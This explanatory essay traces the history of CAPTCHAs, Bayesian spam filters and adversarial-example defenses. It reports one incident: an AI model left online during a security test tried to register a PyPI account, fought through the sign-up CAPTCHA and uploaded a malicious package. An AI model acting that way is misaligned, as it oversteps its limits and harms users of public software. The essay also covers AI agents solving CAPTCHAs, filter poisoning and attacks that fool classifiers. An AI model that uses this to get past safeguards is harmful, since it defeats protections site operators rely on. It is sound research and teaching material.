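Its text puzzles lasted until 2014, when Google researchers tested them with a neural network built to read house numbers in Street View photographs. The network reads a whole string at once instead of first cutting it into letters, which is the step that crowded letters disrupt. It solved the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text 99.8% of the time. The jump from zero in three years is partly because Google had far more data and computing power than three people at Stanford. Von Ahn and colleagues had hoped that people attacking CAPTCHAs would advance AI, but in this case researchers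 broke the CAPTCHA with AI they had developed to improve a map.

### Image grids and behavior scores

In December 2014 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which starts with a box labelled "I'm not a robot." Software examines the visitor's browser and behavior, and clicking the box is often enough to pass. Visitors the software flags as possible bots get a grid of photographs and have to choose, for example, every square that contains a bus.

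Attackers broke the grids in two steps. *Robot Visions* (2026), which describes a newer attack on reCAPTCHA, credits Sivakorn and colleagues with the first deep-learning attack, in 2016. It solved 70.78% of challenges, taking 19 seconds on each. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*. For one kind of grid, they trained an image classifier on about 14,000 labelled pictures of only 13 kinds of object. Google's fixed list of objects, such as buses and bicycles, therefore helped the attackers much as Yahoo's 561 words had.

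Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between people and bots in how many challenges they had to solve to pass reCAPTCHA. They also found evidence that its decision depends heavily on cookies and browsing history, not just the grid. reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, has no puzzle. Google gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1, and the website decides what to do with low scorers. The scoring rules penalize people who delete their cookies, and they are secret, which the 2003 definition expressly ruled out.

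By 2023 the gap between people and programs had reversed on many puzzles. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, timed volunteers on the tests that popular websites used and compared them with published attacks:

| | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distorted text | 50–84% | mostly above 96% on the tests compared |
| Time on distorted text | 9–15 seconds | significantly less |
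| Time on reCAPTCHA images | 18 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The accuracy range is for case-sensitive answers, and the researchers measured it by how often volunteers agreed with each other. They also measured people and bots in different experiments. Still, the repetition trick of 2003 helps only if people already pass more often than bots. If a site required three correct answers in a row on a test that people pass 84% of the time and bots 96%, it would admit 59% of the people and 88% of the bots.

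### Paying people to solve them

Attackers never needed better AI to get past CAPTCHAs, because they could have people solve them. A bot can send the picture to a solving service, where a worker types the answer, and the bot enters it in the form seconds later. This works on any puzzle that ordinary people can solve.

For *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) bought answers from eight services in this market, which charged between $1 and $20 per thousand. Krebs on Security (2010) describes a service at the bottom of that range, Captchabot, whose workers in China, India and Eastern Europe earned pennies an hour. Captchabot claimed a success rate of at least 80% and charged only for correct answers. According to Anderson (2010), Motoyama and colleagues even got two correct answers to CAPTCHAs in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*.

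The 2003 paper defines a CAPTCHA as a cryptographic protocol. After the market for answers had made that view seem irrelevant, Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is an economic obstacle and should be judged by comparing the price of an answer with the value of what it protects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, writes as if the premise had always been "economic rather than cryptographic."

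CAPTCHAs were a weak obstacle when the accounts they protected could be sold, because solving them cost so little. At $1 per thousand, an answer costs a tenth of a cent. Kurt Thomas and colleagues reported in 2013 that merchants were selling fake Twitter accounts for 2 to 10 cents each, so an answer at that rate would have cost 1% to 5% of the sale price. Krebs on Security (2012) described CAPTCHAs as ineffective against automated account creation for as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

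Strictly speaking, paid solvers didn't break the CAPTCHA of 2003, because its threat model didn't include them and they were human, as the test required. But websites wanted to stop bulk sign-ups, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether a person or a program typed the letters.

### AI agents in 2026

Solving programs used to need training on one kind of puzzle, but general-purpose AI models that can operate a web browser, usually called agents, may not. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) found that agents performed far below human level on 20 kinds of interactive puzzle. The best scored about 40%, according to *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

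Nine months later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed an animal-picking puzzle every time and solved a grid puzzle called Bingo in 80% to 90% of attempts. In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of ten kinds of puzzle on uncluttered pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, and all three read distorted text perfectly.

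Results vary a lot with the setup. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only screenshots, whereas Liu and colleagues had also given them a list of the page's clickable elements. With screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 solved only 20% of Bingo puzzles. Across all 20 puzzle types, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 69.2%, against 94.1% for two human testers. People kept a big lead on a few tasks, such as adding up dice, where they scored 83% and no agent scored above 22.5%. The models tested were months old by December 2026, so current agents probably do better.

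Designers have looked for other defenses. Song and colleagues added a check on how the agent had moved and clicked, for example whether it had dragged a puzzle piece in a plausible continuous motion. On the eight puzzle types with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8%. The test didn't include an adaptive attack, such as software that imitates human hand movements.

Liu and colleagues invented 27 kinds of puzzle, involving mirrors, shadows and shapes that appear only when they move. People solved 98.8% of them, and the best agent, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% at a total cost of $3,122. But the designers had kept only puzzles on which a current model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 30%. Low scores from similar models are therefore much less surprising than they look, and they are weak evidence of how next year's models will do.

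Similar puzzles have been broken before. In 2012 researchers who had broken a CAPTCHA with moving letters proposed a replacement in which the letters emerge from visual noise only through their motion. A later attack recognized its words up to 89.2% of the time. Training also helps attackers. Zhang and colleagues raised a small open model's score from 11.4% to 71.7% by training it on their own puzzles, although some of that gain came from teaching it to press the submit button. Anyone who got hold of a system that generates endless new puzzles with known answers, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, would have an excellent source of training data.

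An attacker can use a solver that trains itself. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes research on a system that pairs a fast image detector with a slower general model. When the detector's confidence is low, the general model answers instead, and the detector trains on that answer. The pair solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 types. A CAPTCHA operator could reduce the detector's accuracy to zero by slightly altering the images, but the general model could still read them and retrain the detector. In a simulation of monthly alterations over a year, the solver recovered every time.

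Given all this, it is surprising that a CAPTCHA delayed a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026. During a security test that had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, the model tried to register an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, to upload a malicious package. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the sign-up CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes the model going over the same shapes, unable to decide which was the odd one out, until the puzzle expired. The model eventually uploaded the package, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026).

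### What sites check instead

Many sites now use the puzzle as one signal among several, or skip it. The oldest alternative is a rate limit like the concert-ticket site's, which can also apply to phone numbers or payment cards. Such a limit works as long as attackers can't get new numbers or cards for free.

Device attestation checks the visitor's hardware. Since 2022, for example, iPhones have been able to answer a website's challenge with a Private Access Token, so the visitor doesn't have to solve a puzzle. Apple confirms that the phone is genuine and its account is in good standing, and another company signs the token. The website can then confirm that the device was vouched for without learning whose it is. The token doesn't show that a person is holding the phone, though, so someone with many real iPhones can still run bots on them. Device attestation also excludes people whose devices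 no company will vouch for.

Proof of personhood aims to give each human being exactly one credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. A website can then limit each person to one account without knowing who they are, and it no longer matters whether software fills in the form. But people can sell or lend their credentials, just as they solved CAPTCHAs for pay, and many won't want to have their eyes scanned to open an email account.

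These methods check whether the visitor has something scarce. They no longer rely on the central idea of the 2000 CAPTCHAs, that people can do something programs can't.

### Whether CAPTCHAs were worth deploying

CAPTCHAs look better when compared with no defense. A bot that opened 1,000 Yahoo accounts a minute in 2000 cost its owner almost nothing to run. Ten years later, at $1 per thousand answers, the same bot would have cost $1,440 a day. That wouldn't deter someone who could sell the accounts for several cents each, but any scheme that earned less than a tenth of a cent per account or comment would lose money. That probably includes plenty of spam on small blogs and forums. AltaVista's 95% reduction is consistent with this, although the figure comes from the company that ran the test, and its letters only had to defeat ordinary text-recognition software.

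CAPTCHAs were also easy for websites to install and replace, and most of the burden fell on visitors. In 2008 von Ahn and colleagues estimated that people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. At ten seconds each, that is nearly 280,000 hours a day. Blind visitors often couldn't get through at all.

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs were probably a good tradeoff in the early 2000s for a site like Yahoo, which had few other defenses against bots that opened thousands of accounts a minute. They are a poor tradeoff for a site that still shows them to every visitor, because software now reads distorted text faster and more accurately than people do. Showing a puzzle only to suspicious visitors is easier to justify, since it still hinders attackers a little and most people never see it.

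## Spam filters and the promise to end spam, from 2002

Yahoo put CAPTCHAs on its sign-up page because bots were using its free accounts to send junk mail. That did little for recipients, because spammers could also send mail from their own servers or through other people's. Recipients needed software that could check each message and block spam.

The first spam filters used handwritten rules. Paul Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing them. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) proposed using a computer to work out which words distinguished spam from legitimate mail.

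### How the filter scores a message

The filter first counts how often each word appears in a user's old spam and in their old legitimate mail. Suppose the user has saved 1,000 spams and 500 legitimate messages. The counts for "cash" below come from *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002), and the other two rows are invented.

| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Odds that a message with this word is spam |
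|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 20% | 0.6% | 33 to 1 |
| tonight | 1% | 9% | 1 to 9 |
| unsubscribe | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 |

If a message contains "cash" and "tonight," the filter multiplies their odds, 33 × 1/9, to get about 3.7 to 1, or a 79% probability of spam. Graham's cutoff was 90%, so the filter delivers the message. If the message also contains "unsubscribe," the odds rise to 37 to 1, or 97%, and the filter treats it as spam.

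Graham wrote the same calculation with probabilities. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of spam given each word alone, the combined chance is p₁p₂p₃ / [p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]. This is a simple use of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, so programmers call the filter Bayesian. The formula assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that words appear independently of each other. Neither assumption is true, but the filter still sorted mail very well.

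The full version used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were farthest from 50%. It also scanned the headers, the lines that record where a message came from. To reduce false positives, it counted each word in legitimate mail twice.

### What Graham claimed

In August 2002, Graham wrote, "I think it's possible to stop spam." His filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had not blocked any legitimate mail. He had tested it only on his own mail, using about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages. Many of the legitimate messages mentioned the programming language Lisp, and none of the spams did. Graham didn't think this made his figures misleading, because he wanted every user to train a filter on their own mail.

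The false positives soon appeared. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) counted five in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, including a party reminder and an email from Egypt in capital letters. His filter missed only 4 of about 1,750 spams in one month. Two research groups had published Bayesian spam filters in 1998, but the better one caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham attributed the difference mainly to the groups ignoring headers and partly to their training on so little mail.

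The rest of the 2002 essay is more careful than its opening. Graham wrote that he would call the problem solved if he could keep up his current results, but that spam evolves. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, he also asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. He answered that they would have to make spam look like the recipient's ordinary mail. That December, he argued that padding spam with innocent words wouldn't work, because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their job, which spammers couldn't know.

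Graham hoped filters would eventually make spammers give up. One spammer charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, that mailing would be worth $220, which Graham doubted would cover the spammer's costs.

### Gates at Davos

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told a group at the World Economic Forum in Davos: "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* lists three methods that he described:

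- The sender solves a CAPTCHA or a similar puzzle.
- The sender's computer performs a moderately hard calculation for each message, which only bulk senders would find expensive.
- The sender puts money at risk. Recipients set a price for mail from strangers and collect it only if they didn't want the message.

Gates expected payment to dominate in the long run. Some other reports, such as the Irish Examiner's *Gates predicts an end to spam*, also mention filters.

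Microsoft was already promising less than Gates, its chairman. In Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*, a company spokesman expected spam to fall to "a very manageable level" within a couple of years. Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) pointed out that Gates again said two years that November. This time he only hoped to have spam "under control," according to Brickweb's *Spam under control in 2 years*.

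Charging senders for email never caught on. Clayton (2004), in *A Very Deeply Cynical (But I Venture To Suggest Entirely Damning) Appraisal*, predicted that governments would regulate the payments and middlemen would take 2.5%. Clayton also criticized CAPTCHAs, since spammers could hire people in South India to solve them for $0.11 an hour. When the two years were up, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that the payment idea was as dead as it had been in 2004. An executive at an email security company explained that nobody could charge senders without a way to identify them.

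### The arithmetic of computational puzzles

The cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed computational puzzles for email in 1992. In the best-known version, Hashcash, the sender's computer tries one number after another, combining each with the recipient's address and the date, until a scrambling function produces a result that starts with enough zeros. The recipient can check the answer almost instantly. Such schemes are called proof-of-work.

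A few months after the Davos forecast, Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be:

1. In mid-2004 people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, and spammers sent 47 billion.
2. To get spam down to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzles would have to limit spammers to 250 million messages a day.
3. Spammers don't need to buy computers, because they can use viruses to take over other people's. One virus had recently infected up to a million machines. If spammers had a million machines solving puzzles, each could send no more than 250 messages a day.
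4. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle would have to take 86,400 / 250 ≈ 346 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. At 346 seconds per email, it would have spent nearly six hours a day on puzzles. Busy users would have been worse off, because they send much of their mail in bursts, while hijacked machines can work all night. Laurie and Clayton's slides show that the limit would have affected the 13% of senders at a large British internet provider who sent more than 11 emails in an hour.

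The figure of a million machines was a guess, but a larger number would have required even harder puzzles. According to CircleID, Dwork herself came to agree that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable. CircleID also describes a proposal to rescue it by tracking each sender's reputation. Mail providers ended up relying on reputation, mostly without the puzzles.

### Padding spam with innocent words

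*The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) notes that Bayesian filters had become the standard by January 2004. Spammers responded by adding gibberish to their messages. *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004) quotes an advertisement for a sexual stimulant that included the words "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle."

Adding random words to spam did little to get it past filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes tests from early 2004 in which POPFile, a free Bayesian filter, let through only 0.04% of the spams padded this way.

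The right words work much better. In the example above, one word that is 99 times as common in the user's legitimate mail as in spam would change the odds from 37 to 1 in favor of spam to nearly 3 to 1 against. Graham-Cumming found such words by sending 10,000 spams to one user, each with random words and a hidden image that reported back if the message arrived. A second filter then learned which words had helped. This was a working adaptive attack 17 months after Graham's essay. However, few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one person, and users could stop the attack by turning off image loading in their mail program.

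Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), attacked filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a Bayesian filter, and the other used maximum entropy, a method that sets the weights of all the words together. The table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

| Attack | Test messages | Bayesian filter | Maximum entropy filter |
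|---|---|---|---|
| Educated guessing | none | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 3,000–4,300 | 59 words | 20 words |
| Thorough search | 62,000–69,000 | 29 words | 9 words |

The guessed words were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam, so the spammer didn't have to know the names of anyone's friends. Lowd and Meek attacked filters that many users shared, whereas Graham had recommended personal ones, partly because spammers would find it hard to tune their messages to each. The attack was therefore a serious problem for a provider like Hotmail but is weaker evidence against Graham's own filter.

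The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Adding words from a thorough search to spam reduced the amount the maximum entropy filter caught by 99.9%, and retraining on examples of the attack restored almost all of the lost detection. But they tested the retrained filter only against the old list of words, not against words from a new search. They assumed ("and hope!") that filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find new words.

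### Images, botnets and poisoned training data

Spammers also hid their words in pictures. In August 2003, Graham called this and similar tricks a complete failure in *So Far, So Good*, because the message had to include a web address for the picture and filters recognized the address. Spammers then began attaching the picture to the message and changing it slightly in each copy. Many of these pictures promoted cheap stocks, which readers could buy through a broker without clicking on anything. By late 2006, Palant complained in *What happened to the promised spam solution* that images and randomized text were getting past Bayesian filters. When filters learned to read the text in pictures, spammers distorted the letters, much as websites did in CAPTCHAs.

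Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, did more to keep spam profitable. Salon's *How Microsoft is losing the war on spam* (2005) gives one estimate that they sent over 60% of junk mail, and lists of known spamming addresses couldn't keep up with them. Botnets also undermined Graham's economic argument. *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) mentions a count in which 350 million emails from the Storm botnet led to 28 visits to a purchase page. That is one visit per 12.5 million emails, a rate nearly 200 times lower than the 15 responses per million that Graham quoted as a low figure in 2002. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but responses seem to have fallen about as far as Graham had hoped. Spammers kept sending anyway because they were using other people's computers and electricity.

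Because filters learn from incoming mail, attackers can also try to corrupt what they learn. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), filled messages with 90,000 words from online discussions and sent them to SpamBayes, a popular free filter. When the filter trained on these messages as spam, it learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, so a user might well switch it off.

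That 1% understates the effort, because the messages were enormous. At 2%, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined. They were also easy to catch. Nelson and colleagues tested how much training on each new message would hurt the filter, and in a small trial this check identified every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack that targets specific future mail. For example, a dishonest contractor could send spam full of a competitor's name so that the filter will block the competitor's bid. The check misses this spam because the damage doesn't appear until the bid arrives.

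Graham-Cumming had tried a different kind of poisoning and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. He also noticed that vendors' opinions on whether poisoning worked depended on what they sold. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said it worked, and one that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

### Was Gates right?

An attack is eliminated if attackers permanently stop trying it or can never make it work again, and contained if they keep trying but do little harm. "Solved" sounds like elimination, which is naturally measured by spam's share of all mail sent.

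By that measure the forecast failed badly. The share was about 60% when Gates spoke, according to a filtering company that Datamation cites. CRN gives another company's averages as 77% for 2004 and 68% for 2005. Softpedia's *Bill Gates' Spam-Free World by 2006 Still Flooded with Spam in 2007* (2007) quotes a rise from 56% in 2006 to 72% in late 2007. By 2009, Smith's *Dr Gates was right, or how I learned to stop worrying* put the share at 95%. These companies monitored different mail, so small differences between their figures mean little.

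Spam's share of mail can understate how well filters work. If a filter stops 99% of a spammer's messages, the spammer has to send 100 times as many to reach the same number of people, so better filtering can increase that share.

The alternative is to count the spam that reaches a person. Microsoft preferred this measure in January 2006. According to Slashdot's *Has Microsoft 'Solved' Spam?*, Ryan Hamlin, who ran the company's anti-spam programs, argued that the prediction had come true for people who used the right tactics and advanced filters. The writer Diane Duane replied on her blog that he hadn't seen her spam box lately, but spam in a spam box has been caught by a filter, which arguably supports Hamlin. Palant's complaint that November is better evidence against Microsoft because it was about his inbox. One independent analyst told CRN that spam had been solved because filters had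 made it manageable.

The case for Gates got stronger after the deadline. Merill (2008), in *Bill Gates was right about spam*, reported that Gmail had caught 19,326 spams in 30 days without missing any or blocking a legitimate message. That was one person's experience, but in 2015 Google reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. That figure is far below 60%, though it probably leaves out spam that neither Google's filter nor its users recognized.

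Spam was not solved by 2006 for many people, as Gates had predicted it would be, but it roughly was a few years later for users of the best filters. He was also wrong about payment, which he had considered the most promising method. Smith and Merill both think spam had become a minor problem, and both credit Google.

### What kept spam out of inboxes

Large mail providers judge a message by its sender as well as its words. They track how much mail comes from each internet address and domain, and how often recipients report it as spam. Adding innocent words to a message doesn't conceal the address of the computer that connects to the provider's server. A newly hijacked home computer has no record of sending wanted mail, so a provider can limit or refuse its messages before filtering their content. Many internet providers also stopped home computers from delivering mail directly to recipients'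 mail servers.

Reputation works much better if spammers can't send mail under someone else's name, so providers needed authentication. In 2004 anyone could put a bank's name in the "from" line. Now the bank can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and its servers can sign each message for the recipient's provider to check. Spammers can still register a domain and sign their own mail, but complaints about that mail then count against their domain.

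According to Salon, a working group on a common standard for sender authentication broke up in September 2004 because members didn't want to depend on Microsoft's patents. Google and Yahoo did not begin requiring all bulk senders to authenticate their mail until February 2024, twenty years after the promise at Davos.

Large providers also have far more data than any individual. When a few hundred people report a message as spam, the provider can remove it from millions of other inboxes and retrain its filter. Graham wasn't optimistic about filters that cover a whole network, because spammers could test their messages against a single target, so he put his hopes in personal filters. Lowd and Meek showed that he was right about the weakness, but providers could retrain often enough to tolerate it. He was also right that blocking by address can block mail from innocent people who share a provider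 with spammers.

### Spam written by AI

Graham thought in 2003 that the one trick likely to beat Bayesian filters was to rewrite spam in innocent language. Software for spammers couldn't do that, he wrote, because "It would take AI." Spammers now have AI, and the security company Barracuda and university researchers estimated that it wrote 51% of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025. The figure relies on software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text, and it doesn't measure how much AI-written spam went undetected.

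This has not caused a new surge in spam. The security company Kaspersky put spam at about 47% of the world's email in 2024 and 45% in 2025, well below the peak around 2009. One likely reason is that better wording does not improve a sender's reputation.

AI is probably a bigger help with phishing, in which the attacker poses as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues had AI models research 101 volunteers online and write each a personal email. The link was clicked by 54% of recipients, the same share as for emails written by human experts, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. Graham's argument that spammers couldn't learn the names and terms that make a message look innocent no longer holds for anyone with a public profile.

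Containment also helps less against phishing. A filter that stops 99.9% of advertisements removes nearly all of the nuisance, but one convincing email to an accounts department can cost a company millions. In 2024, Americans reported to the FBI $2.8 billion in losses from scams in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier, or take over a real account, to redirect payments. Mail sent from a real account carries the account owner's good reputation.

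## Defenses against adversarial examples, 2013 to 2025

Lowd and Meek got spam past a filter by adding a few words that the filter associated with legitimate mail. Image classifiers can be fooled in a similar way, and the changes to an image can be too small for people to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled a series of them as ostriches, although they looked the same as before. Battista Biggio and colleagues described similar attacks that year.

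To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, here between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier, and ‖r‖ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact answer is usually too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimization method, which found a barely visible change for every image they tried on every network they studied.

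Random changes to an image do far less damage than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel cut one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, still left accuracy at 51%. Ordinary testing was therefore very unlikely to reveal the problem.

Some adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped examples between two small networks of different sizes, 7% fooled the second network in one direction and 20% in the other, while larger random noise fooled neither network. An attacker without access to a classifier could therefore build a similar one, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original.

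### The one-step attack

The 2013 attack had to solve an optimization problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, and y the correct label.
- θ stands for the network's internal settings, which training has fixed.
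- J measures how wrong the network's answer is.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel. Each number is the rate at which J rises as that pixel gets brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1.
- ε is the most that any pixel may change.

Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The attacker wants to lower the total for a picture of a cat, with ε = 0.01:

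| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Direction | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −1 | +1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | −1 | 0.09 |

The total falls from 0.50 to 0.46, so the answer is still "cat." But a real image has many more pixels. With 10,000 pixels and weights of 1 or −1, the same change per pixel moves the total by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Random changes of 0.01 mostly cancel out, so they typically move the total by only about 1.

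Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. Even a simple weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, and neural networks respond to small changes in their inputs much as weighted sums do. Others had blamed the networks' complexity. In the best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. With a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves handwritten digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

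"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) tested adversarial training as a defense against its own one-step attack. The attack needed so little computation that it could generate new adversarial examples throughout training, and the network learned to label them correctly. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same attack as the training. Later researchers found that networks could pass such a test by learning to make the gradient point the wrong way, which leaves them open to attackers who take several smaller steps.

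### Defensive distillation

A more famous defense followed a year later. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing a large network into a small one. It depends on the last step of a classifier, which turns a raw score zᵢ for each label i into a probability:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

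The sum runs over all the labels. T, the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use it to label the training images again, this time with probabilities. A sloppy 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1."
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
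4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the graded labels to produce a smoother network, whose answer would change less when a pixel changed. They tested it with an attack that some of them had helped develop, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They attacked each network 900 times, allowing up to 112 changed pixels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues thought explained its success.

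Defensive distillation lasted eight months, until July 2016. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported an attack that produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 96.4% of digit images. It changed an average of 36 pixels, well under the limit of 112. As a rough comparison, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network.

Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had disabled the earlier attack without removing the errors. Suppose there are only two labels, and a network's score for "7" is 3 points higher than its score for "1." At a temperature of 1, this gives "7" a probability of 95%, but at 100 it gives only 51%. To reach 95% during training at 100, the network has to learn scores that are 300 points apart. When the temperature goes back to 1, those scores give "1" a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. Computers store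 such numbers with limited precision and round this one to zero, along with the gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. To make the attack work again, they mainly had to divide the scores by 100 before computing the gradient.

Days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the one-step attack, cutting its success rate from 88% to under 1.5%. This didn't answer the objection, because the one-step attack also relies on the gradient and Papernot and McDaniel had not adapted it to the defense. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the result the next month. They also found that dividing the scores didn't make the one-step attack work again, and they couldn't explain why.

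*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image tested against networks trained with defensive distillation. With one of these attacks, fooling a distilled network required changes about 25% larger than fooling an ordinary network for images of digits, and about 80% larger for color photographs, though the photographs still needed much smaller changes than the digits. As the distillation temperature rose from 1 to 100, the old attack's success rate fell from 91% to 0.5%, but the size of the change the new attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

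Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They altered images until an ordinary network confidently assigned them the wrong label, then ran the same images through the distilled network. When the ordinary network's confidence was high enough, the distilled network misclassified all of them too.

Papernot and colleagues measured everything correctly and wrote that their explanation needed further formal analysis. But they mistakenly treated the tiny gradients as evidence that the network was hard to fool, when the gradients were evidence only that it was hard to fool by following gradients.

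### The stop-sign exchange of July 2017

Researchers disagreed about how much adversarial examples mattered outside the laboratory. In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* described the problem as difficult enough to need a serious research effort. That July, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a much more reassuring paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*.

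They reasoned that as a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, it sees the sign from many distances and angles. If an altered sign fools the car at only one distance, the car can rely on what it sees in most of the frames. They used three existing attacks to alter photographs of stop signs, printed the results on ordinary office paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters away. Because the prints were small, these distances corresponded to a real sign several meters away. They then ran YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects, on the photographs. The table shows how often it found the sign.

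| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| One-step attack repeated in small steps | 29% | 27% |
| The 2013 attack | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 meters the attacks made almost no difference, but YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too. At half a meter, two of the three attacks cut detection roughly in half. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windshield. YOLO rarely made a mistake. It labelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

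None of the three attacks was designed to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues knew this, and asked whether anyone could make examples that work from most viewpoints. They also conceded that their way of attacking YOLO wasn't ideal. They concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances," which is a far weaker claim than their title.

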